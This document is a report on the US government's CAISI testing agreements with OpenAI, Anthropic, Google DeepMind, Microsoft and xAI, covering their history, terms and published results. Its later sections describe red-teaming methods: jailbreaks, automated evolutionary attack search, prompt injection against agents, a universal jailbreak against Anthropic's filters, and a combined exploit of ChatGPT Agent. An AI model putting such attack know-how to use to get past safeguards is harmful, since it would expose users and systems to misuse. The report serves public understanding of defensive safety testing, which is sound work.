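# The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's testing agreements with frontier AI developers

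## How the agreements began and survived the change from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of the US government that tests advanced artificial intelligence models, often before the public can use them. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. CAISI gets access to the models through voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

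All five are frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as giving it a series of hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. A pre-deployment evaluation is one done before the public can use the model. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find weaknesses so they can be fixed, which for an AI model often means writing prompts that get around its safeguards. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are memoranda of understanding, written statements of how two parties intend to work together, usually without legal penalties for leaving.

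Governments have reason to test AI models before release because a release is hard to undo. Once a model is public, anyone with access can try to misuse it, and a developer that then discovers a dangerous ability has to fix a product already in use. The Trump administration gave two further reasons in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies includes as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The most powerful systems may soon help with cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. And because American companies lead the field, the dangers in their models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This last reason applies even to models that developers never release.

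### The first agreements, 2023 and 2024

The arrangement is older than CAISI. In November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a new body inside NIST, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Its job was to evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to run tests. The announcement coincided with an AI safety summit in Britain, and the department promised to work with similar institutes in allied countries, including Britain's (UK AISI). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as US AISI's first director, as NIST announced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

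The testing agreements continued the voluntary approach the Biden administration had taken in July 2023, when leading American AI companies made safety and security commitments at the White House. On August 29, 2024, NIST announced the institute's memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements, which Kelly called "just the start," would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release.

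Two months later, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that made the institute the government's main point of contact for AI companies. A White House fact sheet, archived by The American Presidency Project, uses the phrase "primary port of contact." According to the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), section 3.3 of the memorandum directed the Commerce Department, acting through the institute, to establish voluntary, unclassified safety testing of frontier models before their deployment. The next year, a Trump appointee's press release included both the voluntary, unclassified testing and the single point of contact.

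### From US AISI to CAISI

After returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded the Biden executive order under which the institute had been created. The institute survived, but its position was uncertain, and it took no part in an international AI summit in Paris early that year. On May 29, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that the institute would get a new name within days, citing two unnamed sources. One of them had seen a draft press release that kept "safety" in the name and listed largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries.

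Five days later, on June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." It is hard to tell what he was complaining about, since the institute had worked with developers through voluntary agreements and had no power to regulate them. He also promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards."

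The duties that Lutnick set out below this language are much more sober. There are six, and the testing rests on one of them: CAISI is to establish voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks to national security. "Voluntary" means that a company can decline. "Unclassified" means that these tests do without secret information, a real limit in a field where much of what governments know about weapons is secret. (The agreements have since come to allow for classified testing as well.)

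In these evaluations CAISI is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Lutnick did not define "demonstrable," but it presumably covers dangers a tester can show in an existing model, for example by having it find and exploit a software flaw. Risks that so far rest only on argument, such as a future system escaping human control, would then get less attention, as would diffuse social harms such as bias. NIST had described the 2024 work more loosely, as research across "a range of risk areas." Still, the words "such as" leave Lutnick's list open, so it could include other national security risks that a tester can demonstrate.

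Two more of CAISI's duties concern foreign AI. The first is to compare American systems with those of adversaries and to follow the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition. The second is to search adversaries' systems for security flaws, malign foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden ways to gain access to a system or change its behavior. When a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, CAISI can test the model without an agreement because anyone can download and run it. CAISI has since assessed several Chinese models, including two open-weight ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

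Two of CAISI's duties are routine for a unit of NIST. It is to help write guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems, and to coordinate methods and tests with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

The remaining duty differs most from the plans of 2023, when the Commerce Department wanted to "align and coordinate" with allied institutes. Lutnick instead told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Some of the older cooperation still continued, and NIST's news for 2026 includes joint work by CAISI and the British institute.

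### What the "primary point of contact" was for

Lutnick also made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI. If a company builds a model that can write working attack software and answer expert questions about pathogens and nuclear materials, the departments of Homeland Security, Defense and Energy, and several intelligence agencies, all have reason to examine it. Without a primary contact, the company might have to negotiate access and confidentiality with each of them, give an unreleased product to several offices with different security rules, and reconcile conflicting requests.

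A company can sign one agreement with CAISI and deal with one technical staff, and CAISI brings in the specialists. Evaluators from across the government may join the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes of national security experts from several agencies.

The second attraction for companies was an official check on their models without an official veto. Lutnick described it at an awards ceremony on May 27, 2025, in remarks that ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* took from the trade publication Deadline. "You want a place to go," he said, because a company would want to be able to say whether someone had checked its model and whether the model was safe. He added, "we're not going to regulate it." The secretary was about to drop the word "safety" from the unit's name, but he evidently still expected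 customers to ask about safety.

The role gave CAISI no power to direct the other agencies, and the word "primary" did not make the role exclusive. In 2026, authority over the testing shifted toward the White House.

### The Action Plan and the new signatures

Seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, on July 23, 2025, the administration published the AI Action Plan. It consists mostly of recommended actions for federal agencies, more than a dozen of which involve CAISI. The most important one for the agreements is for CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with agencies that know about cyberattacks and weapons. The plan also recommends that CAISI help recruit leading AI researchers into government, keep a set of national security tests up to date, and work with developers to protect their technology from hackers and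 disloyal insiders.

The rest of the list was long for a small unit. The administration wanted CAISI to research how far Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. It also wanted CAISI to produce guidelines that other federal agencies could use to run their own evaluations, to hold meetings of agencies and researchers at least twice a year, and to help with security standards for data centers, intelligence on foreign AI projects and the response to AI incidents. Finally, CAISI was to work with the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, on interpretability (finding out why a model produces the output it does), on methods for controlling AI systems, and on making them robust against attack. Safety researchers had been asking for all three for years, so their inclusion is some evidence against the idea that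 safety had fallen out of favor.

NIST announced on May 5, 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. The announcement gave no date for the revision, but its mention of the plan suggests that CAISI finished after July 2025. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, begun in 2024, were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The two agreements of August 2024 therefore remain in place with new text. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of the joint work in September 2025, a year into the partnership.

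On May 5, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A day earlier, news outlets had reported that the administration was considering an executive action on cybersecurity and some form of clearance for new models before release. Axios called this a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. Officials were worried about models that could hack. Anthropic confirmed that it was talking to the government about one of its models with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

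### A turn away from safety, or a new name for the same work

Observers disagreed from the start about how much Lutnick had changed. Paulo Carvão of the Harvard Kennedy School was fairly mild at first. The day after the announcement, Carvão (2025) wrote that it confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards but moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation." He also found the language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick wanted companies to meet national security standards without being limited by them.

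A month later, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) judged the change more harshly in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*. They argued that the new name marked a deeper change in national priorities, because the way people describe an institution reflects what they think it is for. They saw "a pivot between two competing visions for AI governance," one stressing long-term risk and public accountability and the other putting innovation, speed and global competitiveness above everything else.

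Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took nearly the opposite view. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which the group published, he welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." Carson took the attention to security flaws, model evaluation and the risks of both American and foreign models as evidence that the administration thought innovation and security belonged together. The open question was whether Congress would give CAISI enough money and authority. Carson's praise may be partly tactical, since an advocate who wants a new administration to keep an institute alive has some reason to stress continuity.

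Carson's reading has proved more accurate about the testing itself. CAISI stayed inside NIST, kept the contact role that Biden had created, retained both original partners and added three more. Axios, which had earlier reported an expected pivot from safety to acceleration, noted in May 2026 that the testing had continued. A company that submitted one model in 2024 and another in 2026 would recognize the procedure. Carvão and colleagues are more accurate about the purpose of the work, which officials explained differently by 2026. CAISI's list of named risks is narrower than the institute's was, its six duties do not include public accountability, and it has the task of resisting foreign regulation, which the institute did not have in 2023.

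### The second renaming

The unit changed its name again in autumn 2026. On September 29, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," or SI (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but it keeps the existing legal definition of AI and exempts old rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

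NIST now calls the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its page for the center gives neither a date nor a reason for the change, so the link to the order is an inference, though an easy one to make. The page lists the same six duties that Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI." The only other difference is that "NIST staff" have replaced the agency's Information Technology Laboratory as CAISSI's partner on standards. NIST's older pages still use the earlier names, so US AISI, CAISI and CAISSI all refer to the same unit at different dates.

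## What the agreements provide and how they differ from those of 2024

Under each of its names, the unit has offered companies much the same exchange. They give it access to a model, and it tests the model and tells them what it found. Neither the government nor the five companies appear to have published the text of any agreement, and no copy seems to have emerged under freedom of information law. Outsiders therefore know the terms mostly from NIST's announcements of August 2024 and May 2026, and from slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee in March 2026. Press releases tend to leave out the clauses that would matter in a dispute, such as those on trade secrets, liability and how a party can leave.

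### How a model goes through testing

Before releasing a new model, a developer gives CAISI what NIST's slides call "privileged access," along with a waiver of its terms of service. CAISI needs the waiver because its testers have to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards) and probe it for security holes, which AI companies ordinarily forbid their customers to do.

The developer often gives testers a reduced-safeguard model, a version with some or all of the safeguards removed. If a tester asks the ordinary version to write code that breaks into a hospital's network, it will probably refuse. The tester learns that the safeguards worked against that request, but not whether the model could have written the code. That ability matters because someone may find a wording that gets past the refusal, or may steal the model and train the refusals away. A reduced-safeguard version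 attempts the task, so the tester can score the result. The ordinary version is still worth testing to find out how much effort it takes to break the safeguards.

NIST wrote in May 2026 that developers "frequently" provide such versions, so some models may still arrive with their safeguards on. A low score for one of these models may only mean that it refused many requests. NIST has not said how often developers submit models with safeguards on.

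According to NIST's slides, CAISI runs several kinds of tests. Automated tests measure general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. CAISI also works with other agencies to test for abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Other tests concern agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hide instructions in a message that an agent will read, and the agent may follow them instead of its user's. To study this, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files.

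They also automated the attacks with a red-teaming system that uses evolutionary search. The system tries many attacks, keeps the more successful ones, varies them and tries again. CAISI can then measure how much searching it takes to break a given model. Security benchmarks with a fixed list of attacks often make models look more secure than they are, because a real attacker who fails will try something else.

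Under separate research and data agreements, CAISI gets private benchmarks from organizations outside government, such as METR, RAND and SecureBio. Private benchmarks are useful because their answers are less likely to be in a model's training data.

CAISI turns to the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce for expertise that a measurement agency lacks. US AISI founded the group in November 2024, three months after the first agreements (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). The first members were the Department of Defense (including the National Security Agency, or NSA), the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and carry out risk assessments and red-teaming together. Their remit also covers nuclear security,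 critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, which Lutnick did not include when he listed the risks for CAISI to address in 2025. By May 2026 the group had participants from more than 10 agencies.

The developer then receives the findings confidentially and can use them to strengthen its safeguards. The taskforce also passes findings to other national security agencies "for use in their mission space," according to NIST's slides. That phrase is broad enough to cover attack as well as defense. Evidence that a model is good at finding software flaws is a warning to the people who defend government networks, but the NSA also breaks into foreign networks and might see the model as a useful tool. NIST has not said whether the agreements limit how agencies may use the results.

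Testing can continue after release. This is necessary because pre-release evaluations go out of date as users discover new jailbreaks and developers update their models and connect them to new tools.

### The terms of 2024 and 2026 compared

In the table below, "stated" means NIST has published the information, "reported" means it comes from the press, and "unknown" means neither has made it public.

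| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | US AISI with OpenAI and Anthropic (stated) | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (stated); OpenAI and Anthropic under updated memoranda (reported by Axios) |
| Stated purpose | Research on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce the risks (stated) | Assessing frontier capabilities, improving AI security, and informing the government about capabilities and international competition (stated) |
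| Risk areas | "A range of risk areas," without names (stated) | National security (stated); any list in the agreements themselves (unknown) |
| Access before release | Yes, to "major new models" (stated) | Yes (stated); to which models (unknown) |
| Access after release | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) |
| Reduced-safeguard models | Unknown | Developers provide them "frequently" (stated) |
| Classified testing | Unknown | Possible under the agreements (stated); whether any has taken place (unknown) |
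| Role of UK AISI | Close partner in giving feedback to the developers (stated) | Unknown |
| Feedback to developers | Planned, on possible safety improvements (stated) | Information-sharing that supports voluntary product improvements (stated) |
| Policy basis | Biden's executive order and the companies' earlier voluntary commitments (stated) | Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan (stated) |

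The 2024 and 2026 agreements both center on access to models before and after release, but their purpose has changed. Elizabeth Kelly began her 2024 statement with "Safety is essential," whereas the May 2026 announcement does not contain the word "safety." International competition is a new concern. By testing every leading American model and the Chinese ones as well, a government can measure the gap between them, which the Trump administration evidently wants to do.

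Classified testing looks like the biggest practical change. Lutnick's mandate of June 2025 mentioned only "unclassified evaluations," but NIST wrote eleven months later that the agreements "support testing in classified environments." Some weapons questions seem hard to test any other way. To check a model's answer about nuclear weapon design, an evaluator needs the secret answer for comparison, and even the question may reveal secret information. However, a developer's staff may lack the clearance to hear what their own model got right, which makes the feedback less useful to them.

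In autumn 2026, NIST's page for the renamed center still listed only unclassified evaluations among its duties, although the agreements also provide for classified tests. NIST has not explained the discrepancy, but the center may lead the unclassified tests while agencies with secret material run the classified ones under the same agreements. These classified tests are separate from the classified benchmarking of cyber abilities that President Trump ordered on June 2, 2026. He assigned that work to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, as Senator Budd (2026) noted in a letter to the White House.

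The UK's institute, UK AISI, had a prominent place in the first agreements. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024 and shared the results with the US institute, which did not yet have an agreement with Anthropic. NIST did not mention UK AISI in its May 2026 announcement. That probably reflects how the administration writes press releases more than a break, since CAISI carried out its 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic in partnership with UK AISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model outside these agreements. It is still unknown whether UK AISI has any formal role in the newer agreements.

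Much less is public about the renegotiation of the OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda, because NIST did not list any changed clauses. The 2024 memoranda may already have allowed classified testing or testing of models with reduced safeguards, even though NIST did not mention it. The table therefore compares two announcements, and the contracts could differ by more or less than it shows.

One of the three newer partners may have signed well before May. In the March slides, NIST listed "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA" (GSA is the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency). The "3" most likely refers to the labs alone, because OpenAI, Anthropic, UK AISI and GSA would already make four. If so, a third developer, which NIST did not name, had joined more than five weeks before the announcement.

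### What a company can refuse

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the company's arrangements "voluntary agreements", and the government also describes them as voluntary. It is less clear what a company must do once it has signed. Rozen's Reuters report, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), says the companies "would hand over new AI models" before deploying them, which suggests an obligation. NIST says only that the agreements "enable" government evaluation. It has not announced any rule that a developer must submit every model, provide a reduced-safeguard version or wait for the tests to finish. Changes to the product in response to the findings are explicitly voluntary.

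The 2024 agreements went further than earlier safety commitments to the Biden administration. FedScoop counted 16 companies that had made such commitments, but these did not open the companies' models to government testers in the way the memoranda did. The agreements were also politically useful to the companies. California's legislature had just passed SB-1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* pointed out that the bill, unlike the voluntary memoranda, carried penalties for violations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of his company's agreement that it was important for this to happen "at the national level," which TechRepublic took as a dig at the bill.

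In August 2024, Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, asked what would happen if the institute said not to release a model. The public terms don't cover this case. The 2024 announcement provides for access, joint research and feedback, and the 2026 announcement adds little on this point. Nothing in either lets the government testers block or delay a release, or requires them to say whether a model should be released. As far as outsiders can tell, a company could release a model right after receiving an alarming report from CAISI, and the public might never learn of it because the results are confidential.

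Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed CAISI's findings, but a company would still have reasons to do so. It presumably does not want its product to cause a disaster that the government had warned it about, and the government can stop a model under other laws. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI was only peripherally involved in those decisions, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, although it seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline.

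### More than 40 evaluations

NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations," including some of unreleased advanced models. This is the only official measure of how much testing takes place, and it is imprecise. "Such" refers to a sentence about testing before release, assessment after release and "other research," so the total may include more than pre-deployment evaluations. NIST did not name the models or say how many there were, and a model tested for both hacking and biology might count twice. It also did not say what the evaluators found or whether any developer changed anything as a result. Nor did it say how long the evaluators had, so an afternoon of automated benchmarks and a month of expert red-teaming could each count as one evaluation.

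The figure counts the evaluations that CAISI completed. CAISI published far fewer, but some outlets have confused the two numbers. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for instance, reports that CAISI published more than 40 evaluations, which served as "a shared public baseline." NIST's list of the center's news contains only a handful of model assessments. Most are of Chinese models, but the list also includes a joint pre-deployment evaluation by US AISI and UK AISI.

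### The deleted announcement

The announcement of the three newer agreements stayed on the government's website for less than a week. Rozen reported on May 11, 2026, that the Commerce Department had removed it. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's general website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* found no public statement from the three companies.

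The most likely explanation is a dispute within the administration. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes the removal as part of a fight over AI policy between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials friendly to the industry. No official has confirmed this. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to provide the specific justification by September 1 (Khanna (2026)). No public answer appears to exist.

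The removal did not undo the agreements. In June, Herald Business, citing the New York Times, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted their latest models to CAISI, and two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer that testing was continuing. The removed text also survives, because NIST had sent it as an email bulletin.

### Meta and other developers

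The same report in Herald Business described Meta as the only major American developer outside the testing. The government had been pressing the company to sign, partly through confidential emails. On June 24, 2026, Meta replied, "We hope to sign the agreement soon" (Hale, 2026). No signature has been announced since.

Meta did, however, sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is a set of voluntary safety commitments, described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), and is separate from the CAISI agreements. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign the accord. Nvidia did, but it has no announced testing agreement. The White House also has its own voluntary framework for testing frontier models, finalized in August, but had not released the text by September, according to CBS News'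 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Meta or another developer may have signed an agreement with CAISI without a public announcement. NIST's news list shows no agreements with frontier developers newer than the three from May, but it no longer shows those three either.

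## What the testing found and what the developers say about it

CAISI gives its findings to the developers in confidence, so outsiders know the results of only a few of its tests on American models. The fullest accounts date from late 2024, when US AISI and UK AISI tested one model from each of the first two partners and published the scores. Most of what is public about later tests comes from the companies.

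### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes had agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access to models, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. They began with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two then compared results. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time they had shared results from parallel testing before a release. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published a report four weeks after it. On December 18, they published their report on OpenAI's o1, 13 days after that model's release.

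NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same areas except safeguards. The testers also gave their tasks to older models, comparing the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and o1 with those three and the upgraded Sonnet. These comparisons help show what a release would change, since a model that hacks no better than one already on sale adds little to what criminals can already do.

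| Test | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (average score) | US AISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
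| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The 40 public challenges come from hacking competitions, in which contestants exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14, effectively a tie. o1 solved 18, including three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. Solving those three was the clearest new ability in either report, and NIST judged o1 otherwise largely on par with the older models.

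Only US AISI published results on biology. It used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and Sonnet without tools scored well below human experts on most of them. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 also improved with tools. Testing either model without tools would therefore have understated what a user with ordinary scientific software could get from it.

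The worst results concerned Sonnet's safeguards. In their technical report on the model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) graded its answers to harmful requests from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help). When the American testers asked without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers got a 1. Under each of four jailbreaks, at least half got a 4 or 5. The British testers reused a jailbreak they had developed against the previous Sonnet, and the new model complied with 78% of one set of harmful requests on the first try and 98% within five tries. NIST added that this was consistent with research on other companies' models, so the results do not show that Anthropic was unusually careless.

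The institutes acknowledged that they had little time with the models and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so determined users could probably get better performance from them. They had also tuned their agent software for Sonnet, which may have given it an advantage in the comparisons. The o1 they received was an early version that had trouble using tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. In both technical reports, they warned readers not to take the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release." Dean Ball had wondered what would happen if the institute advised against releasing a model, but in its first two reports it declined to give advice either way.

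Some of the scores are also doubtful. NIST's summary puts o1 at 36% on the apprentice-level challenges, ten points behind the best comparison model, but in the o1 technical report US AISI and UK AISI (2024) put both at 46%. The 36% is probably left over from the Sonnet summary, which gives the same figure for Sonnet, and the o1 summary also calls o1 "the upgraded model" in one place. On the machine-learning test, Sonnet averaged 57% in November, but in December, when it was one of the comparison models for o1, the best of them averaged only 49%. Unless US AISI left Sonnet out of that test, it must have changed the test or its agent software in between. Comparing Sonnet's and o1's scores across the two reports is therefore risky.

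### Were these already CAISI's risk areas?

The dangers that Lutnick listed for CAISI in June 2025 were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Hacking and biology were already central to the testing in 2024. The institutes did not publish a test of chemical abilities, but both included requests about chemical weapons when they attacked Sonnet's safeguards. National security agencies were already involved too. Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with o1's hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

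Neither report covers bias or misinformation. UK AISI's safeguard tests come closest to a broader social concern, as they included requests about self-harm and fraud. The main subject tested in 2024 that Lutnick left out is AI development, meaning whether a model can help build better models. CAISI has kept part of that work, since its March 2026 slides include tests of software engineering. Lutnick's directives thus changed the official description of the testing more than its content.

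### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a statement about their work with CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had been evaluating its models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology for more than a year, but gave no results. It did describe a newer project to find security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites for a user.

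CAISI got early access to the product, which helped its team understand how the system fitted together. In July 2025, the team attacked the released version and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into.

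The team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections would block an attack. It then found it could get past those protections by combining the flaws, which were traditional software vulnerabilities, with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combination worked about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

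This is the best public evidence that the agreements make products safer. OpenAI gave the number of flaws, the success rate and the speed of the repair, and it had little reason to invent an embarrassing flaw in its own product. The case also shows why a team needs both kinds of expertise, since a specialist in conventional software security might have stopped at the two apparently harmless flaws. But CAISI seems to have found the flaws only after the release, so customers were using a vulnerable product in the meantime. OpenAI did not say for how long, or whether anyone else had exploited the flaws.

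The project also differs from the 2024 tests, in which testers mostly examined what a malicious user could do with a model. In the ChatGPT Agent case, the user was the potential victim, so the finding is not evidence either way on whether OpenAI's models could help someone build a weapon.

From May 2025, UK AISI separately attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, meeting OpenAI's staff roughly once a week. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards and models with some of the protections removed. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, policy enforcement and filter training. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, the team could still find attacks that worked across many requests, but developing such an attack triggered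 so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary user who tried.

### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get harmful help from a model. Both institutes tested successive versions of the filters used with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. They found several ways to disguise harmful requests from the filters. They also built software that automatically refined a weak jailbreak into a strong one.

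Their most consequential finding was a universal jailbreak, an attack that works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic decided that the attack revealed a weakness in the design of its safeguards, so the company restructured them to deal with the whole class of attacks. This is more valuable than patching the one attack, because an attacker can often get around a patch with a small variation.

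Anthropic described more kinds of findings than OpenAI did, but less precisely. It did not report how often any attack succeeded or how long the repairs took. It attributed the discoveries to "government red-teamers" without distinguishing CAISI from UK AISI, so CAISI's share of the credit is unknown. Anthropic said it had patched one group of vulnerabilities but was still using the automatically refined jailbreak to improve its safeguards.

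### What the companies found useful

The companies largely agreed on what makes government testing productive, starting with deep access. Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and adapt it to harder ones. It also gave them documents about the safeguards and let them see the scores that the filters assigned to their attempts. Testers could tell from a falling score that an attack was getting closer to working, which an outsider who saw only refusals could not. OpenAI made a similar point about UK AISI's access, and acknowledged that some of the same flaws would be much harder for a real attacker to find without such help.

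Both companies also preferred continuing work with testers to a single test before each release. OpenAI wrote that continuing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations." Anthropic found that testers uncovered more complex weaknesses as they got to know its systems, and it was in touch with them daily during critical phases. The institutes had reached much the same conclusion in 2024, when they attributed some of the uncertainty in their results to short access. Continuing work also suits the companies, because testers who work alongside their engineers for months help them fix many problems, while a formal test before release can bring bad publicity.

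In a short note on September 25, 2025, NIST credited CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements" at both companies and said that CAISI had worked in partnership with UK AISI. This is less specific than OpenAI's account, in which CAISI alone found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. NIST referred readers to the companies' own posts for details. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did the same, but also confirmed that both companies had provided access to non-public tools and safeguard details.

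The governments' endorsement makes it very likely that the published findings are real, but the findings may not be representative, because the companies decided which ones to publish. A company has much more reason to announce a flaw it fixed in a day than to announce one it cannot fix or a model that turned out to be alarmingly good at biology. In 2024, US AISI itself reported publicly that jailbreaks defeated Sonnet's safeguards in most cases. Neither company's 2025 statement includes a comparable figure, so outsiders cannot work out what share of CAISI's findings led to repairs.

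### What the developers disclosed in 2026

Of the three developers that joined in May 2026, Microsoft has disclosed the most. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which it published on the day of NIST's announcement, covers new agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI. Microsoft and CAISI plan to develop shared methods, datasets and procedures for probing AI systems for unexpected behavior and ways to misuse them, with a focus on "safety, security, and robustness risks." The agreement with UK AISI also includes research on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations, a social question that Microsoft's plans with CAISI do not include.

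Microsoft did not name a model that CAISI would test or say how long before release CAISI would get it. The company had no results to report because the agreement was new, but it promised to share what it learns.

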